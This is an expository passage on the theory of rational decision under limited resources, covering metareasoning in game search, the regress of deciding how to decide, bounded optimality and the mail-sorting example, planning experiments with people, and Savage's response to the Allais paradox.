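Maximising this exactly is usually too difficult, so programs use the loop described in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013). The program estimates the expected benefit of each computation it could do next, subtracts the utility lost by running it, and runs the one with the highest net value. It repeats this until no computation has a positive net value, then takes the option with the highest expected utility.

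### Why one-step estimates stop too early

The easiest way to estimate a computation's value is to assume the agent will act immediately afterwards. This is harmless in the first example because one calculation resolves all uncertainty about B. Suppose instead that B is worth 4 + X + Y, where X and Y are each equally likely to be 0 or 4, and the agent can find out each one separately. B is still worth 8 on average, and A is still worth 10.

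If the agent learns only X and it is 0, B is worth 6 on average, so the agent takes A. If X is 4, B is worth 10 on average, the same as A. Neither result improves the choice, and the same is true of Y. A one-step estimate therefore gives each computation zero benefit, and the loop ends without running either, however little time they would take. But if the agent learns both X and Y, there is a 1 in 4 chance that B turns out to be worth 12, which is 2 more than A, so learning both gains 0.5 on average.

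The best plan is to find out X first and go on to Y only if X is 4. If each computation lowers the agent's utility by k, this plan lowers it by 1.5k on average and is worthwhile as long as k is below 1/3. An agent that committed in advance to learning both would lose 2k, and would do better to take A at once if k were above 1/4. When k is 0.3, for example, learning X first has a net gain of 0.05, while committing to both has a net loss of 0.1.

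In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) used one-step estimates but acknowledged that the assumption behind them is "untenable in general". *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (2012) reports that this assumption makes standard algorithms stop too early even in basic problems of choosing among options. Hay and colleagues proved that an optimal agent would continue computing whenever a one-step agent would, but may also continue when a one-step agent would stop. An optimal agent will stop if a one-step agent would stop now and in every state that further computing could lead to. The example does not meet that condition when the penalty for computing is small, because once the agent knows that X is 4, finding out Y has a one-step gain of 1.

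Hay and colleagues propose a better approximation, the "blinkered" policy, which lets the agent plan any number of computations provided they all concern the same option. This would solve the example, since X and Y both concern B. They tested the policy on simulated choices among 25 options with unknown success rates, where the agent could give up some utility to sample an option. The blinkered policy lost less utility than any of the other policies, counting losses from both bad choices and sampling. The one-step policy soon reached states where no single sample could change its choice, and it improved no further.

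A fixed ranking of options by how much they deserve examination would not solve the problem either. In another of Hay and colleagues' examples, the first option is worth 1.5 or −1.5 and the second is worth 1.75 or 0.25, with even chances in each case. Examining either one subtracts 0.2 from the value the agent gets. If these are the only options, the agent should examine the first, because it will choose the second unless the first turns out to be worth 1.5. If there is also a third option worth exactly 1, the agent should examine the second instead, even though the first two have not changed.

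The computation an optimal agent does for a decision costs no more, on average, than the decision is worth, but it can cost more on a particular occasion. Hay and colleagues proved that the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. If knowing everything would improve the choice by 1, and each computation costs 0.01, the average cannot exceed 100. On a particular occasion, however, there may be no limit. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and the other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time. If the cost of each simulation is low enough, the agent should keep simulating the second option whenever its successes and failures differ by no more than one. The two counts could stay that close for a very long time, although the chance of this shrinks exponentially. The cost of earlier simulations doesn't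 affect whether the next one is worthwhile, so the total cost can exceed the value of the decision without the agent making a mistake at any step.

### Metareasoning in Othello and Go

Board games were a natural test, because a program can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. A standard method, alpha-beta search, looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips only lines that provably cannot affect the result. Russell and Wefald wrote an Othello program, MGSS*, that instead chose each step of the search by its estimated value. Both programs used the same function to evaluate positions, and MGSS* soundly beat alpha-beta while examining significantly fewer of them.

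Russell then refined the method so that the program could examine the replies to a move one at a time instead of all together. Suppose α is the value of the move that currently looks best, and the program is considering whether to look further into another move. The expected benefit is

∫ p(x) · (x − α) dx, for x from α upwards

where p(x) is the probability density of the other move's estimated value after the search step. With α = 10 and an even chance that the new value will be 12, this gives the gain of 1 from the first example. The program can ignore any position whose value could not change which move looks best, however unlikely or surprising that position may be.

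| Alpha-beta's search depth | Wins for the metareasoning program | Wins for alpha-beta | Positions examined by the metareasoning program | Positions examined by alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

At depth 6, alpha-beta examined about 60 times as many positions as the program did and still lost more games than it won. Russell calls the results preliminary, and they come from very few games. If two players were equally strong, a given one would win at least six of eight decisive games about one time in seven. The tournament is therefore better evidence that the program examined fewer positions than that it played better. The position counts also leave out the work of estimating which positions to examine. Russell concedes that the formula for the benefit is not easy to evaluate during play, and the program relied on approximations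 and tables prepared beforehand.

The next generation of Go programs estimated the value of a move by simulating many randomised games that began with it. They usually chose which move to simulate next with UCT, a method based on the problem of a gambler choosing among slot machines. Hay and colleagues argue that the analogy is wrong. The gambler has a reason to avoid machines that look bad, because every trial is played for real money. A program has no such reason, because a simulated game usually takes the same amount of computation whichever move it explores. The program also has to stop simulating and make a move, whereas algorithms for the gambler's problem assume an endless series of trials.

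Hay and colleagues modified an existing Go program, Pachi, so that it chose which first moves to simulate by an upper bound on the value of the information, and used UCT for deeper moves. The program stopped when the estimated value of another simulation fell below one millionth, and saved the rest of its budget for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64 per cent of its games on a 9 × 9 board against the unmodified UCT engine. Each experiment was repeated 1,000 times, so luck probably doesn't explain the result. But the opponent was not Pachi's strongest engine, and the researchers had chosen the stopping threshold by trying several. The advantage was largest for medium budgets, because stopping early led to bad moves when there were few simulations, and the saved simulations helped little when there were many.

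These programs show that a rough estimate of the value of thinking can be worth the computation it takes. They fall far short of type II rationality, and Russell and Subramanian see no reason to suppose that such approximations are optimal in any sense.

### The regress

Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation. In the example with X and Y, working out the best plan for thinking took longer than adding X and Y would have. The gap widens quickly as the number of possible computations grows. Suppose an agent could do any of 20 computations, each with two possible results. Each computation is either not yet done or done with one of two results, so the agent could be in any of 3²⁰ states, about 3.5 billion. Unless the problem has some helpful structure, finding the best plan means considering a large share of those states, while doing all the computations takes 20 steps.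 Russell and Subramanian remark that choosing computations is often harder than the original problem.

An agent with type II rationality is therefore still an ideal agent in one respect. It accounts for the effort of calculating what to do, but chooses those calculations as if choosing took no effort. Counting that effort too leads to the question of how to choose efficiently, and so on. Critics raised this regress against act utilitarians, and it may be what Savage meant by "paradox". Thorstad describes it as a series of larger and larger decision problems. The first is how much to save for retirement, the next includes the ways of deliberating about that, and the one after includes the ways of choosing how to deliberate. Each improves on the one before for the same reason, so there is no obvious place to stop.

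The regress creates a practical problem because an agent that tried to follow it to the end would never act. It also creates a problem for the theory. If an agent chooses its acts imperfectly because choosing better takes effort, Lipman asks, why should we suppose that it chooses its methods of deciding perfectly? An answer to one problem may not address the other.

### Taking the hierarchy to its limit

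Lipman addresses the theoretical difficulty. He begins with the acts open to an agent and a set of states representing its uncertainty about them. Each computation that could reduce this uncertainty is a further option. The agent may be unsure how long the computation takes or how reliable it is, so the model needs more states to represent this new uncertainty, and more options for reducing it. For the household on the flood plain, the first level contains only insuring and not insuring. The second adds working out a larger table first, and the third adds finding out whether the larger table would be worth working out. Lipman looks for a point at which the options include every available way of reducing the agent's uncertainty, and the states cover all its uncertainty about those options.

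Levels 1, 2, 3 and so on are not enough in general. A method could investigate a question from level 1, then one from level 2, and so on without end. It would draw on every finite level and so belong to none of them. Lipman therefore continues the series past the finite levels, using the transfinite numbers of set theory. He assumes a ceiling, which may be infinite, on how many levels one computation can draw on. The number of different histories of results that one method can generate also has a ceiling. If the series is long enough compared with both ceilings, no method can draw on levels all the way up, and a further level adds nothing.

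The transfinite levels may matter less for real agents than they seem to. Lipman shows that the ordinary series is enough if the number of steps is limited and each computation has finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many levels. A digital computer with a deadline would plausibly meet those conditions.

In Lipman's model, only the modeller climbs the hierarchy, in order to describe the agent's situation completely. The agent takes whichever option looks best to it before it has done any computing, and its options include thinking further. Lipman concludes that economists can assume an "optimal" choice of decision procedure without contradicting themselves.

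This answers the charge of inconsistency well, but it helps less with the normative question. An agent whose first impressions of its options are completely wrong meets Lipman's condition as well as a shrewd agent does. Lipman acknowledges that the theorem does not explain how to construct the final set of options or where the first impressions come from. Thorstad objects that as the problems in the series get larger, they look less and less like anything a bounded agent faces. This objection has limited force against Lipman's modelling, since only the modeller has to consider the larger problems, but it has more force against anyone who uses the limit to say what agents rationally ought to do.

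### Hoping that the levels agree

Mongin and Walliser had separately examined the regress in *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision* (1988), and Philippe Mongin later studied whether its levels might converge. Suppose that, beyond some level, the best option at every level eventually leads to the same act. One could then recommend that act without completing the series, because going further up would not change it.

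Thorstad reports that Mongin found a solution only where the agent's deliberation leads to the same act whatever the state of the world. The first worked example suggests why this condition is so restrictive. When finding out about B costs 1.5, the agent should take A without calculating, and thinking about whether to calculate would only add to the cost, so every level of deliberation leads to A. When the calculation costs 0.5, the agent should do it and then take A or B depending on the result. The levels then don't all lead to a single act, because the calculation is useful. Convergence therefore supports a recommendation mainly where the agent had little reason to deliberate.

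### Stopping when things are good enough

The social theorist Jon Elster proposed that the agent should at some level stop deliberating and act, and that it can do so rationally by satisficing. A satisficer sets a standard and takes the first option that meets it. The household might buy the first policy it finds that covers the whole house for under $4,500, without asking whether a longer search would be worthwhile.

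Thorstad objects that acting without further thought does not guarantee a satisfactory result, and that satisficing requires a standard, an order for looking at the options, and a way to adjust the standard if nothing meets it. The household could deliberate about each of these, so the regress can start again with the question of why $4,500 and not $4,000.

These objections show that satisficing does not justify stopping, but an agent can stop without first having a justification. A household can stop deliberating out of habit, or because it runs out of time, without first deciding that it ought to stop, so the regress need not paralyse anyone. Thorstad agrees that agents should make decisions at some level without deliberating at a higher one, but thinks that a solution to the regress has to argue for this. Elster's proposal describes how the regress ends in practice and leaves open whether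 a particular stopping place is a good one.

### Settling the policy in advance

The remaining proposal is to do the metareasoning before the agent has to choose. A designer works out a policy for when to compute and when to stop, and builds it into the program as a rule that takes little computation to apply. The game programs already did some of this. The Othello program used stored statistics about how move values vary, and the Go program used a threshold that its designers had found by trial. Russell suggests that a program can also learn what a type of computation is worth by recording how much that type has improved past decisions, so the designer need not derive the policy by hand.

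This proposal has the advantage that one policy can serve many decisions. Suppose the firm that sells insurance software spends $200,000 finding a good rule for how long its program should examine each client's case. With a hundred thousand clients, that is $2 per client, and the firm recovers the money if the rule improves the average decision by more than $2. A household that spent as much on a single decision would waste nearly all of the money. The firm can also test different rules on past cases, which someone making a single decision about flood insurance has little chance to do.

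The regress remains, because the firm has to decide how long to look for a rule. No theorem determines when it should stop, and it will presumably do so when the money runs out or the improvements become small. But the program it sells does not have to make that decision, and acts on time. The drawback is that the policy may be good only for the cases it was designed for. A threshold tuned for Go on a small board could work poorly on a larger one, and a rule learned from ordinary winters could end deliberation far too soon in a year of exceptional floods.

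A good policy can produce a bad deliberation, just as a good rule for buying insurance can produce a bad purchase. Thorstad accepts this, and treats the rationality of an act and of the thinking behind it as separate questions. Russell and Subramanian argue that the difficulty with type II rationality cannot be solved by looking for the best deliberation for a single decision. They ask instead which program would do best on a given machine in a given range of environments, because programs are what a designer controls. Such a program has the property they call bounded optimality.

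## Judging the program instead of the single choice

The computer scientist Eric Horvitz introduced the idea of bounded optimality in 1987. Russell and Subramanian gave it an exact definition in 1995 and proved that certain programs for a very simple machine satisfy it.

### The best program for a given machine

The definition starts with a machine M and with L_M, the set of all programs that M can run. E is the set of environments the agent might face, each with a probability p(e), and U assigns a utility to everything that happens in an environment from beginning to end. Running a program l on M produces a pattern of behaviour, Agent(l, M), which covers what the agent does at every moment, given what it has perceived so far. The value of the program is

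V(Agent(l, M), E, U) = Σₑ p(e) · U(what happens in e when the agent behaves this way)

and a program is bounded-optimal if no other program in L_M has a higher value. The formula has no separate term for the cost of thinking, because doing nothing while the program calculates is part of the behaviour, and U already reflects the results of the delay.

A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find a perfect move, but in a tournament it would lose on time. Russell and Subramanian call such a program calculatively rational, meaning that it eventually arrives at the choice that would have been right when it started, in this case perhaps 10⁵⁰ times too late. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any of 2 to the power 2²⁶ programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Only a tiny fraction of these play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected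 score against a given population of grandmasters. A bounded-optimal chess program therefore exists for that computer, even though Russell and Subramanian claim that no program can play on it as an ideal agent would.

The best program will still make moves that an ideal player would reject. It has to divide its time among all the positions it meets, and extra calculation that prevents one mistake may cause a worse one later by leaving too little time. The insurance firm's half-of-wealth rule could be bounded-optimal for a similar reason, even though it leads the household to buy flood cover at $5,000 when it would do slightly better without it. Testing for this case across a hundred thousand clients might use more computing than the better choices are worth.

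Limits on memory can change what is best even when time is plentiful. If two ideal agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma a fixed number of times, the only equilibrium is for both to defect in every round. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are instead simple machines with a limited number of internal states, as long as that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds. In the simplest case, the machines have too few states to count the rounds, so neither can single out the last one for defection. Russell and Subramanian regard this as essentially a result about bounded optimality.

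### Sorting letters against the clock

Russell and Subramanian's worked example is a machine that sorts mail. It scans the postcode on each letter and has to send the letter to the right bin or to a reject bin. If the next letter arrives before it has done so, the machine jams. The interval between letters varies, but a signal warns the machine when the next one is about to arrive.

The machine has a set of rules for reading postcodes. Each rule takes a known time to run and gives the right answer in a known proportion of cases. A program is a list of rules to run in order, and when the signal comes, the machine acts on the answer from the most accurate rule it has finished.

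If the machine knew exactly when the next letter would arrive, the best program would be the most accurate single rule that finishes in time. If there were no deadline but each second of running time reduced the value of the result by c, the best program would be the single rule with the highest q − ct, where q is its accuracy and t its running time. Running more rules would gain nothing in either case. But when the deadline is uncertain, running a quick rule first can be worthwhile, because it gives the machine something to act on if the deadline comes early.

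Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten seconds. A quick rule is right 20 per cent of the time, a medium rule takes five seconds and is right 50 per cent of the time, and a slow rule takes seven seconds and is right 70 per cent of the time. The table gives the proportion of letters each program sorts correctly, first when the quick rule takes two seconds, as in Russell and Subramanian's example, and then when it takes one second.

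| Program | Quick rule takes 2 seconds | Quick rule takes 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| Quick rule only | 16% | 18% |
| Medium rule only | 25% | 25% |
| Slow rule only | 21% | 21% |
| Quick, then medium | 25% | 30% |
| Quick, then slow | 21% | 28% |

Each figure is the sum of the rules' improvements, each multiplied by the probability that its rule finishes in time. For the best program in the last column, the quick rule adds 20 points with probability 0.9. The medium rule finishes after six seconds, so it adds another 30 points with probability 0.4. The figure is therefore 18 + 12 = 30.

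The slow rule, though the most accurate, is therefore a poor choice as a program. On a letter that allows nine seconds, it would be right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the program that runs the quick and medium rules. But the designer cannot tell in advance which letters will allow nine seconds, and the slow rule gives no answer for the 70 per cent of letters that allow less than seven seconds.

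Finding the best list is harder with more rules. Russell and Subramanian proved that some optimal list runs its rules in increasing order of accuracy. If a rule comes after a more accurate one, the machine will never act on it, so the designer can delete it and let the later rules finish sooner. With 40 rules, this still leaves 2⁴⁰ lists, about a trillion. Instead of checking each list, Russell and Subramanian's algorithm builds a table of the best list ending with each rule at each time. For 40 rules that take from 1 to 40 seconds, it needs on the order of a million steps.

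They tested the method in a simulation with 40 imaginary neural networks of this kind, whose accuracy rose with running time from 59 per cent at one second to 99 per cent at five. The best sequence and the best single network both performed best when letters arrived about every ten seconds. At that rate, the sequence scored about 7 per cent higher on a measure that combined accuracy, rejections and speed. The gain required no extra computing power and grew as arrival times became more variable. Its size depends on the accuracy curve the researchers assumed, and they did not run the program on real mail.

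The proofs also assume that the designer knows how accurate each rule is. Russell and Subramanian relaxed this by letting a learning algorithm find the rules and estimate their accuracy from examples. If each learned rule is within ε of the best rule with the same running time, and each estimate is within δ of the rule's true accuracy, the resulting program is within ε + 2δ of the bounded-optimal one. The guarantee holds with high probability, given enough examples.

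### Allowing for a faster machine

A program that is best on one machine may no longer be best after a small hardware upgrade. Complexity theorists face a similar problem, and they usually ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms. Russell and Subramanian do the same with a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has it if there is some constant k such that, in all sufficiently complex environments,

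V*(l on a machine k times faster) ≥ V*(any other program on the original machine)

where V* is the value in the worst environment of a given complexity. In other words, the program needs only a faster machine to do as well as any rival. The constant can be as large as one likes, so the property means little in practice if k is a million.

The weaker property lets a designer build one program that copes with any deadline. The designer finds the best program for a deadline of one second, then for two, four, eight and so on, and runs them one after another. Suppose a rival program would finish after t seconds. The first deadline that is at least t seconds is less than 2t. The programs up to that point take less than 4t seconds altogether, because each deadline is twice the one before. A machine four times faster therefore finishes them before the rival finishes on the original machine, and its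 answer is at least as good.

With the original three rules, the general program sorts about 55 per cent of letters correctly on a machine four times faster, compared with 25 per cent for the best program on the original machine. Most of the gain comes from the hardware, since the best program on the faster machine would sort 58 per cent correctly. But the general program scores only three points lower, and its designer did not need to know how often letters arrive. In the mail simulation, the general program on the faster machine beat the specially tuned programs at every arrival rate tested.

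Without a signal to stop it, the general program needs a standard for when an answer is good enough, much like Elster's satisficer. Here the standard is justified because the designer sets it at the quality that the best program for the given time pressure would reach.

### Human thought as the best use of limited resources

Psychologists have used the same idea to explain how people think. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, describe two usual explanations for behaviour that falls short of the optimum: people may lack the mental machinery to do better, or they may have adapted to an environment unlike the laboratory. They combine the two by having the theorist specify a machine with human limits, the environment it has adapted to and a utility function. The theorist then works out the best program for that machine and compares its behaviour with people's. The theorist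 does the optimising without claiming that people do it too, which avoids a regress of decisions about how to decide.

Forgetting illustrates the role of the environment. John Anderson and Lael Schooler argued that the chance of needing a piece of information falls regularly with time, and that human memory fades to match. If so, forgetting could be optimal in ordinary life but look like a defect in an experiment where people need old information as often as new.

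Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out a closely related approach, resource-rational analysis, in 2020. According to *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), it treats bounded rationality as optimality under constraints, whereas others had treated it as a departure from optimality. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) explains that it adds a penalty for using cognitive resources to the agent's utility function. The metareasoning formula includes a similar penalty, but in resource-rational analysis the theorist works out the best strategy for a whole range of problems, and the person uses no cognitive resources to choose it.

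### An experiment on planning

Researchers cannot directly observe the steps of someone's planning, so *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* introduced a task in which people carry out those steps on a screen. Members of the same group later used the task in a larger series of experiments. Participants move a cartoon spider three steps through a web, collecting a gain or loss at each location. The amounts are hidden at first. Clicking on a location reveals its amount but imposes a three-second wait. Each click represents a step of thinking, and the wait represents the time that step takes.

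In the first experiment, 95 people each played 25 rounds. Each location was equally likely to hold −10, −5, +5 or +10 points, and people could click only on locations next to the start or to one they had already revealed. The researchers calculated the best possible clicking strategy for a range of costs per click. The strategy is mostly to look further along whichever path seems best so far, and to stop when one path is far enough ahead of the others.

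People did much the same. They clicked on a path with the highest expected value 81.5 per cent of the time, compared with 51.7 per cent for random clicking and between 74.6 and 100 per cent for the optimal strategy, depending on the cost of a click. On average they won 4.94 points more per round than random clicking would have, and 0.92 points fewer than the best strategy could have with the same number of clicks. They were also more likely to stop clicking when one path was well ahead, though the size of the lead influenced them less than it should have.

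These results would also fit people who always search this way, whatever the problem. A second experiment, with 298 people, therefore varied where the large gains and losses could occur on four paths of five steps. For one group the extreme amounts were all at the start of the paths, for another they were all at the end, and for a third they could be anywhere. The best strategy for the first group was to check the start of every path, and for the second it was to follow one path to its end before trying another. People's clicks shifted as the theory predicted. For example, when the extreme amounts were at the end, people continued past small early losses to reach them.

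In a third experiment people could click anywhere, and those who knew that the largest amounts were at the end went there first. But when the amounts were equally large everywhere, people kept searching forwards from the start, and 92.4 per cent of the time they clicked on a location whose predecessor they had already revealed, compared with 75.5 per cent for the optimal strategy. This made little difference to their results, since a strategy that only searches forwards does almost as well as the optimal one. Over the whole series of experiments, the optimal model predicted people's clicks better than combinations of known heuristics in seven of eight environments.

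The experiments give good evidence that people adapt their planning to the problem. They are weaker evidence about everyday planning, because the webs were small, the result of each move was certain, and amounts stayed on the screen once revealed, so nobody had to remember them. It is also unclear how people find such good strategies. The one-step estimates used in early metareasoning programs scored badly on the task and were poor predictors of people's clicks.

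### Teaching people the derived strategy

If a theorist can work out the best strategy for people with limited resources, it should be possible to teach it to them. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) tried this with a version of the spider task in which each click cost $1. The first location on a path held a gain or loss of up to $4, the second up to $8, and the last either $24 or $48. The best strategy is to check the final locations first and, on finding a gain of $48, go there without looking at the rest of the path. An ideal agent that could reveal everything for free would sometimes find a better route. But the first two locations can change the total by at most $12 either way, so looking at them is rarely worth the cost.

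The researchers divided 151 people into three groups for ten practice rounds. One group received feedback on how they planned. After a bad click, they saw which locations they should have checked and had to wait, with longer waits for worse mistakes. Another group received similar feedback on the moves they chose, and the third practised without feedback. Everyone then played 20 rounds without help. On a scale where 0 is the expected score for choosing paths at random and 100 is the score of the best strategy, the planning-feedback group averaged 94.4, the move-feedback group 73.5 and the no-feedback group 77.0. The planning-feedback group began by checking a final location in 97.7 per cent of rounds, compared with about 65 per cent in the other groups, and this difference accounted for the whole improvement.

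The benefit carried over to a harder task, with five steps instead of three, and was still present a day later. It was much smaller on a task that looked different. In an experiment where 963 people planned road trips by looking up hotel prices, the group trained to plan scored 52.2, while people who had practised without feedback scored 43.9. Those trained on their moves scored 48.8, which was not significantly different from the first group's score. In another experiment, people kept using the taught strategy in an environment where it had no particular advantage. Callaway and colleagues think such tutors should not be used in practice until people can learn when the strategy applies.

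This method has beaten control groups in randomised experiments, which gives it stronger support as prescriptive advice than Bell, Raiffa and Tversky could claim for expected utility analysis. The evidence is strongest for tasks similar to those used in training, where the researchers wrote the rules and could calculate the right answer. *Leveraging AI to improve human planning in large partially observable environments* (2023) extends the method to problems where people can observe only part of their situation, which are closer to ordinary life.

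### What counts as the machine

To call a program the best for its machine, we have to decide what counts as part of the machine. Horvitz acknowledges on his page *Bounded optimality* that different constraints define different classes of bounded optimality. If the insurance firm's programmers can use only rules with a single threshold, the half-of-wealth rule may be the best available. If they can also use square roots, a program could calculate expected utility from the two-column table with little computation, and it would decline cover at $5,000. If a machine can run only one program, that program is bounded-optimal however foolish it is, while on a machine without limits the bounded-optimal program acts as the ideal agent would.

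An engineer can usually find a machine's limits by looking at its hardware. This is harder in psychology, because any bad choice might be the best one for a mind with some undiscovered limit. The planning researchers treated the habit of searching forwards as a sign of such a limit. In the road-trip version of their task, the optimal model predicted people's searches best only after they added this habit to it. *More Than Irrational* (2025) goes further with a general model of limited memory, the limit that the spider task had removed. Each addition can improve the fit, but a theorist who may add constraints freely can explain any choice as rational.

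The defence is to test a proposed limit on new evidence. The second planning experiment did this by changing the environment and predicting how people's strategies would change. The teaching experiment provides the opposite check, on whether a mistake comes from a fixed limit at all. People without training on their planning failed to start with a final location in about a third of rounds, but ten practice rounds almost eliminated the mistake, so its cause was evidently not a fixed mental limit.

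### Which environments, and who finds the program

A program's rank also depends on the environments the designer has in mind. If letters in the table's example always arrived eight to ten seconds apart, the slow rule would sort 70 per cent of them correctly and the combination of quick and medium rules only 50 per cent, which reverses their earlier order.

The standard is useless if the range of problems is too narrow. Suppose the only problem in E is to say whether the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π is 0 or 1. One short program prints 0 and another prints 1. Whichever is right is bounded-optimal, though it calculates nothing and nobody knows which one it is. A high score shows that a program reasons well only if the range is wide enough that a lucky guess cannot score highly.

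This example also shows that a best program can exist without anyone being able to identify it. Russell and Subramanian emphasise that bounded optimality is feasible by definition, since some program in L_M always achieves it, but the designer still has to find that program. John Binder showed in 1994 that this can be hard even for the mail sorter. If the designer can learn about the deadlines only by asking for their probabilities at one point in time per question, any method of finding the best list needs an exponential number of questions in the worst case. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for larger sets of programs. Callaway and colleagues could not calculate the best strategy exactly even for their five-step task, so they scored people against an approximation.

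Under bounded optimality, the designer therefore has to do the difficult calculation, and the designer is a bounded agent too. An intractable search does not show that the standard is wrong, for the same reason Bales gave in defending act utilitarianism. But it does mean that bounded optimality is itself a criterion for judging programs, so designers need a separate procedure to search for them.

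The criterion is still expected utility. V is a sum of probabilities times utilities, as in the flood table, except that the options are programs and the outcomes are everything that follows from running them. Russell and Subramanian treat U as part of the designer's problem, and the agent need not represent it. The mail sorter, for example, has only a list of rules and the order in which to run them. A designer who rejects expected utility, perhaps because Allais's cases seem to show a flaw in independence, could rank the programs by another formula and might choose a different program for the same machine.

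## What human choices and simple rules show about the ideal

Critics often cite two findings against expected utility theory. The first is that people break its axioms, sometimes after careful thought. This is compatible with the theory if they do so by mistake, but harder to reconcile with it if they understand the axioms and still refuse to follow them. The second is that simple rules that ignore information can give better results than elaborate calculation. This seems to be a stronger objection, since it suggests that an agent could do worse by imitating the ideal.

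### Two choices over lunch

In May 1952, Savage presented his axioms at a symposium in Paris. During a lunch break, Allais asked him to make two hypothetical choices, and his answers broke one of the axioms. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, use Savage's own account to reconstruct how he reacted. He later published the choices with prizes in dollars:

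| | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Gamble 3 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. To see the inconsistency, let winning nothing have utility 0, $500,000 have utility a, and $2,500,000 have utility b. If Gamble 1 is better than Gamble 2, then

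a > 0.10b + 0.89a, and so 0.11a > 0.10b

But if Gamble 4 is better than Gamble 3, then 0.10b > 0.11a. No values of a and b satisfy both conditions. Someone who is cautious enough can consistently choose Gambles 1 and 3, and someone bolder can choose 2 and 4. The household on the flood plain, with $360,000 and square-root utility, would choose 2 and 4.

Savage's pair of choices is still attractive. In the first choice, a very large fortune hardly seems worth even a small risk of losing a large one. In the second, the chances of winning are almost the same, so the bigger prize seems better.

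### Savage's hundred tickets

Savage thought that anyone who tentatively accepts a normative theory has a duty to study the cases where it seems to lead him astray. He went back to the gambles and imagined them as a lottery with a hundred tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
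| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

In each choice, the two gambles pay the same if one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, so Savage needed to consider only the first eleven tickets. For those tickets the two choices are identical, because in each he must decide whether to give up $500,000 for a ten-to-one chance of $2,500,000. Savage found he would rather keep the $500,000, so he now preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. He wrote that in reversing his preference "I have corrected an error", although he still felt drawn to his first answer.

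He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio, because the new total of $2,228.41 seems hardly any higher. The man then realises that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it.

The comparison explains why the first answer is tempting, but not why it is wrong. As Dietrich and colleagues note, $93.85 seems small beside the price of a car and large beside nothing. Similarly, the difference between an 89 and a 90 per cent chance of winning nothing seems smaller than the difference between no chance of winning nothing and a 1 per cent chance. Savage had read the probabilities and prizes correctly at lunch. He changed his mind because he approved of the second way of looking at the gambles, and someone else could go through the same steps and decide to trust the first.

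A defender of Allais can justify these choices by appealing to regret. A person who takes Gamble 2 and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain $500,000 and may always regret it. A person who takes Gamble 4 and draws the same ticket was probably going to win nothing anyway. If regret is part of the outcome, the two zeros in the column for ticket 1 stand for different outcomes, and Savage's first answers were consistent with the axiom. But the axiom then rules out much less, because a theorist who can add feelings to the outcomes whenever needed could excuse almost any pair of choices.

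The same difficulty arises when an adviser uses Savage's method to help someone. Bell and colleagues apply it to the two lung cancer treatments in McNeil's study. They imagine an urn of 100 balls, each with one label giving the patient's outcome under treatment A and another giving the outcome under treatment B. The labels can be arranged so that 78 balls have the same outcome on both, and the patient can ignore those. On the other 22, treatment A leads to death during treatment for 10 and at least five more years of life for 12, while under treatment B 21 live for between one and five years and one dies within the first year. This makes the choice much clearer. But an imaginary patient, Ms Jones, might ask whether she would be told what was on her ball's other label. If she would, the outcome she could have had may matter to her, and Bell and colleagues think an adviser has to take that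 seriously.

### Asking people whether they have made a mistake

Savage's change of mind suggests a test of rationality. In 2010, the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa proposed that a person's behaviour is rational if she does not wish to change it after seeing an analysis of it. If people drop their Allais choices once they understand the argument against them, the choices were mistakes by their own standards. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote in their 1979 paper on prospect theory, a descriptive alternative to expected utility, that people normally correct such anomalies when they notice them. Yet according to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a handful of experiments since Gilboa's proposal have tested whether violations are mistakes.

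Dietrich and colleagues describe a test of this kind that Paul Slovic and Tversky had already run in 1974. They gave Allais's two choices to 29 people, and 59 per cent answered as Savage had at lunch. Those people then read Savage's argument, attributed to a fictional "Dr S". The others, whose choices were consistent with the theory, read an argument for the Allais choices by a fictional "Dr A". When everyone was allowed to choose again, most people in both groups kept their original answers. Dr A's argument was slightly more persuasive than Dr S's, but the prizes were imaginary, and with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance.

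Other economists have since repeated the test with 147 people and real payments, and the result held up. Before reading an argument, 87 people made consistent choices, and afterwards 86 did. Savage's argument persuaded 32 of the 60 inconsistent people, but the case for Allais made 33 of the 87 consistent people inconsistent. Half of the 32 people Savage persuaded had originally made the reverse of the Allais choices, taking the risk in the first problem and playing safe in the second, which hardly anyone defends. By the end, 50 people made the Allais choices and only 11 made the reverse ones. Reflection seems to have removed many of the violations that had no reason behind them, while those that Allais had a reason for became more common.

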